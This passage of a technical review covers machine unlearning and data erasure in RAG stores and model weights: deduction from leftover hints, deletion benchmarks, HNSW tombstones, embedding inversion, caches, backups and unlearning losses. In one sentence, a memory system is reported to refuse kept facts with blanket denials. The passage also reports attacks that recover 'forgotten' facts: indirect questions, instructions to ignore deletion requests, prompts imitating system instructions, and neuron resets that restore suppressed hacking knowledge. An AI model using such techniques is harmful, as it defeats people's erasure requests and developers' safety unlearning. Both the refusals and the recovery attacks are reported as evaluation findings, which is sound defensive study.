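In their example, the target fact is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. A model that has lost this fact may still contain two others, that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and that he is Camila's husband, and one of their rules recovers the target from those two. In real life the rule would fail if Wyatt were Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Many deductions from documents are similarly likely but uncertain, and they can still harm the person concerned.

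A removal set is minimal if leaving any fact out of it makes the target deducible again. One target can have several minimal sets, and the ADDRESS has four. Wu and colleagues wanted to score an unlearning method against the minimal set it came closest to removing. They note that finding this set can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is efficient in every case, so they used a randomised search. The search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the targets in their data.

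Researchers trained four small models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. They measured recall, the share the method removed of a minimal set of facts that must go so the target can't be deduced, and accuracy, the share of the other facts that survived. No method reached 0.8 on both. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but preventing the model from deducing it could mean removing more than ten facts.

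Those models are now old, and the result concerns weights. The operator of a store has an advantage, because deleting one document leaves the others intact. The remaining difficulty is choosing which documents to delete. For models, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes choosing what to remove by mapping the facts that support the target, then looking for the set that is easiest to remove while still breaking every route to the target that the researchers have verified.

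*MemCut* tests the choice of records in stores of long conversations. It planted 456 secrets in 15 conversations, which averaged 2,893 messages each. One message disclosed each secret, and about eight others hinted at it. A model given all the hints worked out 96–99% of the secrets, but a model given only the most useful hint for each secret never worked one out. The questions were multiple choice. The model could decline to answer, and an answer counted only if it was correct with the options in two different orders.

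The researchers first deleted only the disclosure. In the simplest store, which kept every message word for word and computed nothing from it, the share of correct answers through the system's own search fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. They then skipped the search and gave the same model all the surviving hints, and it still answered 96–99% correctly.

Next they deleted ten more messages per secret. The system used the deletion request as a search query, and a language model picked ten of the top twenty results. Correct answers through search dropped to 8–11% in the plain store, so someone testing only through a chat window might have thought the deletion had worked. But when given the surviving hints, the model still recovered 41–46% of the secrets, and 39–76% across all five store designs.

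Ten deletions should have been plenty. A cut needed three messages on average and never more than five. The main trouble was that the top twenty results contained only about half of the hints, because a search for the request returns messages that resemble the request. In one case a user asked the assistant to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. The deduction ran through four links:

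1. The company hired the firm.
2. A certain woman owns it.
3. She is married to a certain man.
4. He is the chief financial officer.

Two messages supported each link, so the operator had to delete both messages for at least one link to block the deduction. The eight messages ranked from 3rd to 141st in similarity to the request. When the model was given twenty candidates, it deleted one message from each of two links, which left both links supported. When it was given fifty, it deleted both messages about the marriage, and the deduction failed.

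Secrets of this kind, which link different people and firms, were the hardest to remove. In the plain store, 67–73% of them remained recoverable, compared with 1–18% of secrets that depended on adding up several values, such as the payments that make up a debt. Losing one of those values makes the total wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that every message in the example above mentioned a person or firm connected to the request, so following names might have found them all. An operator looking for traces of the ADDRESS should search for the employee, the street and the people who deal with her, as well as for text that looks like an address.

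The researchers designed these secrets to leave a trail of hints, and nobody has yet shown how common such trails are in real stores. The experiment also gave the model the hints, which an outsider would have to find. But an agentic RAG system that runs several searches for one question can do some of that searching for them.

### Documents that are innocent by themselves

A minibus timetable isn't a record of where an employee lives, so whether it has to be removed depends first on whether the standard is forgetting or secrecy. Xu and colleagues include independent facts that merely correlate with the target only when the request covers them. Comparison with a reference store gives the same answer. A store built without the staff file, the memo and everything derived from them would still contain the timetable, the invoice and both emails, and a reader could still deduce the address from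 them. Leaving them in place is therefore compatible with forgetting, just as a retrained model can forget a person and still infer their health status, but it isn't compatible with secrecy. *MemCut* describes its condition as forgetting, but in the terms used here it is a condition for secrecy.

The wording of the request also affects which records should be deleted. If the employee asks for all her personal data to be erased, both emails qualify because they are about her, and deleting them also prevents both deductions. If she asks only for her address to be erased, it isn't obvious that either email qualifies.

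The duty could arguably extend further. She wants to keep people from learning where she lives, and she gains little if the system can work it out from four documents and state it in one sentence. A RAG system can also piece scattered information together more thoroughly than the name searches at issue in *Google Spain*. But the remaining documents serve other people and purposes, and the duty would have no clear limit. Somebody who already knows that the minibus stops at her door needs only the timetable, so a rule that considers what readers might know could cover almost any document.

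The more workable rule treats deduction as a matter of secrecy and requires deletion only of records that contain the target or derive from it. If the operator can easily prevent a deduction, for instance by deleting one sentence from an email, they should do so. Otherwise, restricting who can search the documents or blocking the answer is better than destroying a document such as a timetable. But once the software has deduced the address and cached the answer, the cached answer contains the target and must be deleted like any other copy.

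### Whether the request reaches the store

A person who wants something forgotten may simply tell the assistant. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built a benchmark called BEMULA to find out what happens then. It consists of 50 invented conversations spread over many sessions, with 135 requests to forget something and 1,742 test questions. The requests are of six types:

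| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A study plan and a favourite cycling trail |
| Whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| Inferred fact | 13 | How long the user has lived at their current home, which they never stated |
| Period of time | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| Replacement | 21 | An old taste in restaurants, to be replaced by a new one |

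Each conversation has a control version in which small talk replaces the deletion requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could produce the fact after the control version. Without this check, a system that had never stored anything would get full marks. Further questions test whether the system still knows facts that nobody asked it to forget and whether it can learn new facts of the same kind. They also test whether it reveals the target fact under five kinds of attack, such as an indirect question or an instruction to ignore earlier deletion requests. A language model graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on 98 of 100.

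Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a model with no separate memory, which received the whole conversation in its prompt. The table gives percentages, first with GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying language model and then with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| System | Forgot the target | Kept other facts | Resisted attacks | Requests passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in prompt | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 | 0 / 0.7 |
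| Naive RAG | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 | 0 / 0 |
| LangMem | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 | 0 / 1.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 | 0 / 0 |
| A-MEM | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 | 0 / 0 |
| LightMem | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 | 0 / 0 |
| SimpleMem | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 | 0 / 0.7 |

The best result, 1.5%, is two requests out of 135. With a third and weaker model, Qwen3-32B, no system passed any.

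Most of the systems had no way to act on the request to forget. Naive RAG, which saves every message and searches them all, embedded the request and stored it as one more message. A request that repeats the fact, such as "please forget that I live at 12 Mill Lane", therefore adds another copy of it to the store. LightMem merges and updates its records offline, too late for a request made in conversation. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. A-MEM can rewrite an old note when a new message arrives but cannot delete one. Mem0 can delete records, but only if its processing of the new message triggers a deletion, which rarely happened. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it forgot none of the single facts.

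LangMem was the only system that could remove records during the conversation through a dedicated function, which is off by default and which the researchers turned on. With GPT-5.6-Luna it deleted too much, including a street address that no request had mentioned. Its score of 20.0 for keeping other facts somewhat overstates the problem, because it also recalled only 50.4% of the facts it should have stored in the control conversations. The model with the whole conversation in its prompt could not delete anything, but with DeepSeek it refused too often. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed to give a fact it should have kept, it made a blanket statement that it did not have the information.

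After replacement requests, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time on the two stronger models, but the old value usually remained, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attacks aimed at it. Requests covering a category or a period were the hardest because they require the system to find many separate records. Recovering a "forgotten" fact seldom took any skill; against Mem0 with GPT-5.6-Luna, an indirect question worked almost every time.

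The pass rate makes these systems look worse than they are. To pass a request, a system must correctly answer every question about it and three about unrelated facts, an average of roughly 15 questions in total. A system that got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about a fifth of requests. A system can also fail because an attack never worked at all, since the scoring counts an attack as resisted only if the same attack succeeded on the control conversation. The separate columns are a better guide, but their results are also poor, with no system forgetting much more than half of the targets.

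BEMULA is more lenient than *MemCut* about inferred facts. It allows a system to keep the facts that imply a conclusion, provided the system no longer states that conclusion, even when a question leads it through the steps.

The researchers never called a system's delete function because they wanted to see what a user's words alone would do. In a company RAG system that searches documents and does not save its chats, those words would normally change nothing in the store. The employee who wants her address removed has to reach someone with permission to delete records, and that person has to know which records contain it.

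## Erasing the fact from the index, caches and backups

When the operator calls the vector database's delete function for every record on the list, the database confirms almost at once, and later searches usually no longer return the records. *Ghost Echoes* reports 270 trials on five vector search systems in which the researchers deleted the top result for a query and ran the query again. The deleted record never appeared among the first 40 results. But many databases only mark the record as deleted, and its contents stay on disk until a later clean-up.

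### Why a node cannot simply be taken out

Comparing a question with every vector in a large store would take too long, so most vector databases search a graph instead. The usual type is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a layered graph in which every vector is a node with links to a limited number of nearby nodes. The bottom layer contains all the nodes, and each layer above it contains fewer, with longer links that let a search cross the collection quickly.

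A search starts at an entry node in the top layer, moves repeatedly to the neighbour closest to the question, and drops down a layer when no neighbour is closer than the current node. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest nodes found so far and checks their neighbours, stopping when it has checked the neighbours of every node on the list.

Suppose node X holds a chunk with the ADDRESS. A holiday rota, H, links to X, and X links to a pension letter, P. Searches can reach P only by this route. If the software erases X without changing any other links, P is still on disk but no search can find it, and H still has a link to an empty slot. The software can't easily remove that link, because each node stores only its outgoing links, so X's record doesn't show that H links to it.

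Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *MERIT* that storing incoming links too would double the link data and slow every update, while finding them exactly requires scanning the whole graph. Two existing deletion methods run a limited search for them instead. On a standard set of a million vectors, the first method found 42% of the incoming links on average and the second found 66%. After the researchers deleted half the vectors, recall (the share of the true nearest neighbours that a search returns) fell from 0.996 to 0.988 with the first method and rose slightly with the second.

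Obvious repairs do worse over time. Singh, Subramanya and colleagues (2021), in *FreshDiskANN*, tried cutting every link to and from a deleted node, and also tried bridging the gap by linking H directly to P. They deleted 5% of a million vectors, put the same ones back, and did this 20 times. The contents were identical after each cycle, so recall should have stayed level, but it fell steadily in all three kinds of graph they tested. The links had become too sparse. Ordinary pruning drops a link from p to p″ if p also links to some p′ that is closer to p″ than p is. Singh and colleagues drop it only if

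α · d(p′, p″) ≤ d(p, p″), with α > 1,

where d is distance, so the detour through p′ has to bring the search much closer. With this rule recall stayed stable over 50 cycles, even when each cycle replaced half of the index.

A popular HNSW program has a related fault. It gives a deleted node's slot to the next new vector and rewires the neighbours, which can leave a node like P with no incoming links. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) deleted and reinserted 5% of a dataset about 3,000 times. By the end, 3–4% of the vectors were unreachable and recall had dropped by about 3%, and making the search more thorough didn't help.

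Unreachable nodes are a problem for removal as well as search. If one holds another copy of the address, a vector search for the street misses it, so the operator leaves it off the list, and the next rebuild makes it searchable again. The operator should therefore compile the list directly from the stored text and document numbers.

### From tombstone to erased bytes

The usual compromise is a tombstone, a mark that keeps node X out of the results but leaves it in the graph. Searches still travel through X to reach P, so X's vector must stay readable for the search to compute its distance from the question. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an average search took 672.7 distance computations both before and after 50 of 1,000 nodes were marked as deleted.

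Tombstoned nodes also take up places on the candidate list, so databases eventually clear them out. In this process, called compaction, the software writes a new copy of the data without the deleted records and discards the old one. Singh and colleagues let deletions accumulate to between 1% and 10% of the index, then repair the graph in one batch. For an index of nearly a billion vectors, merging in 5% deletions and 5% insertions took about a tenth as long as a full rebuild. Because the timing is chosen for efficiency, a person waiting for erasure may wait a long time.

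Qdrant's documentation page *Optimizer* shows how long deleted records can stay in the database. Qdrant divides a collection into segments. In its sample configuration, it rewrites a segment to clear out deleted records only when the segment has at least 1,000 records and more than 20% of them are marked as deleted. In a segment of 100,000 chunks, the two that contain the address could remain until about 20,000 others are deleted. Any rebuild of the segment also removes them, so an operator can force their removal by changing the collection's HNSW settings, which triggers a rebuild.

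Hosted databases leave the operator less control. Pinecone marks data for deletion, makes it inaccessible to all users and promises to delete it permanently within 90 days, so an address deleted on 1 March may stay on its disks until 30 May. An engineering article from Pinecone explains part of the delay. Each write creates a new file instead of editing an old one, and a clean-up job runs every four hours to remove superseded files that nothing still refers to. A monthly scan looks for files that a crash left without any reference. Customers can recover a whole deleted index for 30 days.

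Weaviate clears its tombstones at an interval the operator can set, and the clean-up may take longer as the index grows. Oracle rebuilds the HNSW graph after a certain proportion of changes and saves a full copy of each new graph to disk, so a copy saved before the deletion may still contain the vector.

The keyword index needs its own clean-up. According to Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*, the Lucene search library sets one bit to mark a document as deleted and reclaims the space only when it merges segments. Until then, words that occur only in deleted documents, such as an unusual street name, stay in the index.

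*Ghost Echoes* argues that even a completed deletion leaves a trace, because the links around X were built while X was present. This is true of a graph that hasn't been rebuilt, and it matters under the strictest definition of forgetting. But the paper's experiment doesn't show that the trace affects anything. It compared search results before and after deletion, and these differ after any successful deletion because another record takes the deleted one's place. The median shift was 0.1522 both after deletion and after a full rebuild without the record. The reference store would be made by the same kind of rebuild, so the measure can't distinguish a trace from a clean removal.

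### A leftover embedding is a leftover copy

Software can turn an embedding vector of 768 numbers back into text. Vec2Text, which John Morris and co-authors published in 2023, starts with a guess at the text, embeds it, compares the result with the target vector and revises the guess, repeating the process several times.

Chakraborttii and colleagues loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into the database Chroma, deleted 500 with the ordinary delete call and read the index file directly. All 500 deleted vectors were still there and matched the originals almost exactly. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function. They couldn't read Weaviate's files, so they inferred that its vectors persisted because disk use grew after deletion. That growth is weak evidence of what remains after the next clean-up.

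They then measured how often the reconstructed text contained the right details:

| Deleted records | Recovered often | Recovered rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | Places 46.4%; personal names 25.5% | Organisations 6.2% |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | Gender 73.4%; first name 65.0%; surname 49.9%; diagnosis 28.0% | Hospital 4.9%; date of birth 0%; record number 0% |

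The reconstructions get most of the wording wrong. The Wikipedia passages averaged 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1, while vectors that the researchers had overwhelmed with random noise still produced text scoring about 0.07. Names often survive, though, and luck doesn't explain this, since text generated from 200 random vectors never contained a patient's real surname.

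Nobody tested street addresses. The employee's name and town are probably easier to recover than her house number, since names and places were recovered fairly often and record numbers never were. Leaking just her name and town would still be serious if she lives in a small village.

These rates depend heavily on the embedding model. Vec2Text had been trained for the model used to produce the figures above. On OpenAI embeddings it scored 0.020, and on real intensive-care notes 0.005. After further training on medical text and a better search for wording, the score on the notes rose to 0.232, though this covers only the records the researchers retained. Their test doesn't support their conclusion that an attacker needn't know which embedding model the victim used, because the researchers used other models only to judge how close the finished reconstructions were to the originals.

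Still, a vector that resists inversion today may not resist it later, and two newer methods, Zero2Text and ZSinvert, are designed to work without training for a particular model. Inversion is also fast. One pass took 30.7 milliseconds, so a single graphics processor could process a million vectors in under nine hours. Compression gives little protection, since storing each number in one byte kept 93% of the ROUGE-L score.

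A personnel file may also contain a photograph. With a different embedding model, the researchers used other photographs of the same people, still in the database, to match deleted face vectors to the right person among 158 in 99.17% of cases.

Qdrant stores each vector in the same segment as its payload, the data attached to the vector. In a RAG system the payload usually includes the text of the chunk. When a record is marked as deleted, that text probably remains with the rest of the record until compaction, so an intruder may be able to read it without inverting the vector.

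### Copies outside the index

The RAG software may have a semantic cache, which stores past questions as vectors together with their answers. When a new question is close enough to an old one, the software returns the saved answer without searching the index. Somebody else who asks the same question in different words can therefore get the answer that the colleague in personnel received. Several people may have asked, so the operator should empty the whole cache. The only drawback is that the software has to generate the answers again.

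The operator should empty the cache only after searches can no longer return the address, because otherwise the next question about it would put it back in the cache. Pinecone's *Check data freshness* warns of a slight delay before changes reach queries. If the database has several replicas, which are identical copies that share the work, one may also lag behind, so the operator should wait until every replica has dropped the records.

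Operators can easily overlook copies in logs. Many record each prompt to investigate bad answers, and the prompt contains the retrieved chunks. Grafana Labs documents two deletion modes for its log store, Loki. The "filter-only" mode hides matching lines from queries but leaves them in storage, while "filter-and-delete" also removes them from storage. An operator who chooses "filter-only" makes the address secret from people who search the logs but does not erase it. The database Qdrant also writes each update to a write-ahead log before applying it, so the address stays in that log until the entry for the original upload is removed. If an outside company runs the language model, that company has also received the prompts and may have kept them.

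Backups are harder to clean because they exist to undo deletions. To clean last night's snapshot, the operator would have to restore it, delete the records, compact the database and save it again, then repeat this for every older snapshot. Most operators will prefer to let old snapshots expire, but restoring one before it expires brings the address back.

Deleted records can also return without a backup. Aerospike's *Durable deletes* warns that they may reappear when the database restarts and rebuilds its index from storage. The remedy is a tombstone that outlasts the record and includes its key. Similarly, an operator can keep a list of deleted record numbers apart from the backups and use it to delete those records from every restored copy before anyone can search that copy.

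Finally, if the original staff file stays in the shared folder, the weekly indexing run splits and embeds it again, and the database treats the chunks as new records. The operator can prevent this by deleting the file or, if payroll needs it, moving it to a folder that the indexing software doesn't read. Somebody may still upload an old copy. The fact might also return legitimately, for example if the employee gives her address again next year to have a laptop delivered. Xu and colleagues make the rules for legitimate return part of the removal request.

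### What each remedy costs

**Rebuilding the index** from the surviving vectors and deleting the old files removes the deleted vectors, the tombstones and the old links together. Singh and colleagues report that a rebuild takes 1.5–2 hours on a 48-core machine for 100 million vectors. That is a burden for a web search company whose data changes all day. A personnel department with 100,000 chunks would need only seconds at the same rate, and its data doesn't change much, so rebuilding after each erasure request is the sensible choice.

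**Destroying a key** can make a record unreadable even in copies that the operator can't edit. The software encrypts each record under its own key, and the operator destroys that key when a deletion request arrives. This works on an existing snapshot only if the record was already encrypted when the database took it and the snapshot doesn't include the key. The server also has to decrypt vectors into memory, because an ordinary graph search can't use encrypted ones, and anything it writes back to disk unencrypted remains readable after the key is destroyed.

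Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a version that encrypts vectors when the deletion request arrives and then discards the key. Deleting 500 vectors this way took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 8 milliseconds using a separate key for each record and 2.25 seconds for a rebuild. Recall fell to 90.4% with the encrypted vectors still in the graph. In their comparison, the researchers list the text as still recoverable after a rebuild, but only because they assume an attacker copied the files beforehand. They acknowledge elsewhere that the same attacker could defeat key destruction.

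Where the key is stored matters as much as the encryption. The database SQLite doesn't overwrite a deleted key, so someone with the disk may find it. In a related test, disguising the vectors with a secret rotation cut the ROUGE-L score to 0.073. Undoing the rotation, as an intruder could with the matrix from the server's settings, returned the score to 0.215. Keys therefore belong in a separate key-management service or hardware module. The proposed method also issues a signed certificate of deletion, but because the operator signs it, it shows only that the operator recorded a deletion, not that every copy of the key is gone.

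**Provenance tags** record the source document's number on every chunk, summary, cached answer and log line made from it. They require one extra field per record and some care in programming, and they let the operator find all the tagged copies with a single query. The operator still has to erase those copies, and the tags must be in place from the beginning. Like any record of lineage, they also miss separate documents that repeat the fact, such as a colleague's memo.

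**A block list** makes the indexing software reject a deleted document if it turns up again. Its weakness is that it has to remember something about what it blocks:

- A document number reveals almost nothing but misses a copy with a new number.
- A hash, a short code computed from the file, catches an exact copy under any name but misses one with a single changed comma.
- A hash of the address itself catches it in any document that writes it the same way. It is also easy to reverse. If the country has 30 million addresses, a computer that tries a million a second finds the match within 30 seconds.
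- An embedding of the address catches rewordings, but it is another leftover copy.

Mixing a secret key into the hash stops anyone without the key from testing guesses, though the operator still can. A list that blocks the address alone would also reject the minibus timetable, which mentions 12 Mill Lane for a different reason. For the address, document numbers and keyed hashes of whole files are the best compromise. They won't catch a retyped copy, so the operator has to search for the address again from time to time, asking the employee for it if nobody else has kept it.

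### Deleting the ADDRESS, step by step

The steps below follow the flow of data, so that no step refills a place the operator has already cleaned. If the address puts the employee in danger, the operator should take the RAG system offline until step 4 is complete.

1. **Stop new copies.** Pause the weekly indexing run and stop the software from saving answers, summaries and prompts. Everyone who could get the address before still can.
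2. **Remove the originals.** Delete the staff file from the shared folder, or move it if payroll must keep it, and delete the colleague's memo. Add both to the block list. Users can still get the address from the RAG system, which has its own copies.
3. **Delete the records.** Call the delete function for the chunks of both documents and for the profile summary, in the vector index and the keyword index. Wait for every replica to catch up. Users can still get the address if their question matches a cached answer.
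4. **Empty the caches.** Ordinary users can no longer get the address from a stored copy, though they can deduce it from the minibus and flower records if the operator has left those in place. Administrators and intruders can still read it in logs, index files and backups.
5. **Clean the logs.** Use the mode that removes lines from storage, and ask any outside model provider to delete its saved prompts. Anyone with the index files or backups can still get the address. So can the provider's staff until it deletes the prompts, and Xu and colleagues point out that an acknowledgement from an outside party doesn't verify removal.
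6. **Erase the bytes.** Rebuild the vector index, merge the keyword index, and delete the old files, saved graphs and write-ahead logs. An intruder who reads the live files now finds nothing, but a specialist might recover deleted files until the disk overwrites them. If a hosting company runs the database, its staff may have access until its retention period ends.
7. **Deal with the backups.** Take a fresh snapshot and delete the older ones, or destroy the record's key if the snapshots hold it only in encrypted form. If older snapshots have to stay, keep the list of deleted record numbers ready for any restoration. Until the last of them expires, anyone who can open one can get the address.
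8. **Restart the indexing run** with the block list in place, and check the store again after the first run. The address is then available only outside the store: to payroll staff who need it, to the colleague who remembers it, and to anyone who copied the files before the operator began.

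## Dealing with what the model's weights already know

Suppose an operator has deleted a novelist's biographical note and everything computed from it. A user asks where the novelist was born, and the search returns nothing relevant, but the model still names the right town because it learned the birthplace in training. Removing this knowledge from the model requires changing its weights. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can do this, usually with a short extra round of training.

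That training needs examples. The forget set might pair forty differently worded questions about the novelist's birth with the name of the town. The retain set would contain questions about the novelist's books and about other writers' birthplaces, so that the model doesn't lose those as well. Xu and colleagues write the aim of most such methods as minimising

J(θ) = λ_f L_f(θ) + λ_r L_r(θ) + γ Ω(θ, θ₀),

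where θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the new ones. L_f falls as the model loses the target, L_r rises as the model gets worse on the retain set, and Ω is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. The multipliers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts.

### Four ways to train a fact out

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss. For a set D of questions x with answers y that are T tokens long, this is

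L(D; θ) = −E[(1/T) Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)],

which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Gradient ascent does the reverse and raises the loss on the forget set. Used alone it can ruin a model, because the loss has no upper limit and the training keeps pushing after the fact has gone.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, set out three methods that try to limit the damage. **Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on the retain set:

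L_GD = −L(D_f; θ) + L(D_r; θ).

**KL-regularised ascent** keeps the first term but changes the second. It holds the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model, whether or not they were correct:

L_KL = −L(D_f; θ) + E_{D_r}[D_KL(p_θ₀ ‖ p_θ)].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in the text. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

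**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) makes the push on the forget set fade as it takes effect. Let Δ be the change in the log-probability of the whole answer since unlearning began. The loss is

L_NPO = −(2/β) E_{D_f}[log σ(−βΔ)], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Its slope with respect to Δ is 2σ(βΔ). At the start, Δ is 0 and the slope is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the slope falls to 0.54 once the town's name has become about 22,000 times less likely (Δ = −10). At Δ = −50 it is 0.013, and training barely changes that answer.

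**Representation misdirection** (RMU) ignores the answers and scrambles the model's internal processing of the topic. The operator picks a layer of the network and a random direction u. Let h_θ(s) be the activations, the numbers that this layer produces for a text s. In its standard form the loss is

L_RMU = E_{D_f} ‖h_θ(s) − c·u‖² + α E_{D_r} ‖h_θ(s) − h_θ₀(s)‖²,

where c sets how far to push and α how strongly to protect everything else. Text about the novelist's birth now produces the same meaningless activations whatever it says, and later layers have little to work with.

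Gradient difference, KL-regularised ascent and RMU use a retain set to protect other knowledge, but no retain set covers everything a model knows. The NPO loss doesn't use a retain set, so its only safeguard is that its updates shrink as the model forgets. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for damage that the standard tests miss. In the worst case, an unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of their test questions, although the original model could answer them.

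### Comparing with a model that never learned the fact

A reference model for the BIRTHPLACE is hard to build because it would require retraining without every page that mentions it. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a widely used benchmark, avoids this problem by using 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors, 20 for each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. For the reference model, they fine-tune a copy of the starting model on only the remaining authors.

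For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark computes a truth ratio. In its original form this is

R = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer),

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A model that knows the fact gets a low R. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses a variant from OpenUnlearning, a common testing toolkit, so truth ratios from different papers aren't always comparable.

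Forget quality then compares all the ratios from the unlearned model with all those from the reference model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes it as a p-value. This comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. A p-value near 1 means the test found almost no difference. The survey names the original model as the comparison, but that must be a mistake, because a high score would then mean unlearning had changed almost nothing.

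A high p-value is weaker evidence of forgetting than it may seem. With two forgotten authors there are only 40 questions, so the gap has to reach about 30 percentage points before p drops below 0.05, compared with about 10 points for 400 questions. The score also depends only on the probabilities of answers that the researchers wrote in advance, so it doesn't directly measure what the model writes when asked.

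### What happens when the questions change

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, also presented the work in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on Microsoft's research blog (30 November 2026).

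Four of the methods change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two change only the prompt. SPUL adds a learned sequence of vectors, and ICUL adds examples that include a wrong answer.

| Method | Forget quality with 2, 10 and 20 authors forgotten | Attack success with 2 forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 / 0.965 / 0.942 | 72.8% |
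| SimNPO | 0.999 / 0.924 / 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 / 0.988 / 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 / 0.466 / 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 / 0.006 / 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 / 0.088 / 0.006 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

For the attacks, a second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions in eight styles and revised the versions that failed. A third model, trained on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it disclosed. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

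Simple attacks worked almost as well as elaborate ones. The style closest to a direct question succeeded 77.5–82.5% of the time, compared with 82.5–90% for prompts that claimed special authority or imitated system instructions. Multiple-choice questions were the least successful, at 45–70%. Even after unlearning with SimNPO, which had nearly perfect forget quality, the model usually revealed the answer.

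It is harder to say how much knowledge survived, because the study has no attack rate for a model that never learned about these authors. Some answers are easy to guess, including the paper's main example of a recovered fact, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The judge also made mistakes. It gave a score of 0.739 to a response that invented an architect father and a journalist mother for an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer. A human checker disagreed with the judge's verdict on three of ten responses, two of which were false alarms.

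How close NPO came to real forgetting depends heavily on the missing rate. If a model that had never seen the authors scored 40%, NPO's drop from 87.5% to 72.8% would be about a third of the way. If it scored 70%, the same drop would be more than four fifths of the way. Guessing can't explain everything, though, because one NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing.

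The leak rate for the same models was much lower, at 2.95% (33 of 1,116 answers), when they were asked plain questions in seven other languages. Here an answer counted as a leak if its overlap in word sequences with a reference answer passed a threshold. No answers in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted as leaks, but if the reference answers were in English, this measure would give that result for any answer in those scripts. Gupta and colleagues say they didn't check the threshold against human judgement, so the low rate is weak evidence that the models leaked little.

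Evidence from inside unlearned models also suggests that much of the knowledge remains. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic examined 23 models that had been made to unlearn hacking knowledge. On WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, some models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter, no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

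In several models, some suppressed answers ranked first again after a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons were reset to their earlier behaviour. With gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the answer seemed to form partway through the network and disappear only near the output. In an earlier experiment, which 新智元 also describes, Deeb and Roger restored accuracy to 88% of its old level by retraining on other facts from the same set.

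This is a serious weakness for an operator facing an erasure request. The EDPB's test for an anonymous model includes the means the controller is reasonably likely to use, and an operator that can unlearn a fact has the access needed to reset neurons or train the model again. Weight unlearning can make the BIRTHPLACE harder for ordinary users to get, but a high forget-quality score is no evidence that the operator couldn't recover it.

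### When retrieval supplies the fact again

Even if unlearning works and the model alone no longer gives the town, the RAG system may still give it, because the software can find the town in a document and paste it into the prompt.

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far tools such as web search restore unlearned facts, using RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real public figures. Answers were scored by how much of the reference wording they contained. Qwen-3-4B scored 57.7 on the facts it was meant to forget, and unlearning with NPO reduced this to 44.6. With tools, the unlearned model scored 68.6, close to the original model's 74.6 with the same tools. In a similar test on copyrighted books, the score fell from 37.9 to 9.7 after unlearning and rose to 29.8 with tools.

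Unlearning the birthplace from the model's weights achieves very little if the RAG system can still search the web, because many public pages name the town.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that the problem goes deeper than a forgotten document or an open search tool. Their target is the use of unlearning to stop a model from doing something harmful, and the argument runs as follows:

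1. The developer wants the model to be unable to do a certain thing, such as give instructions for a bomb. Which training records taught it to do so is beside the point.
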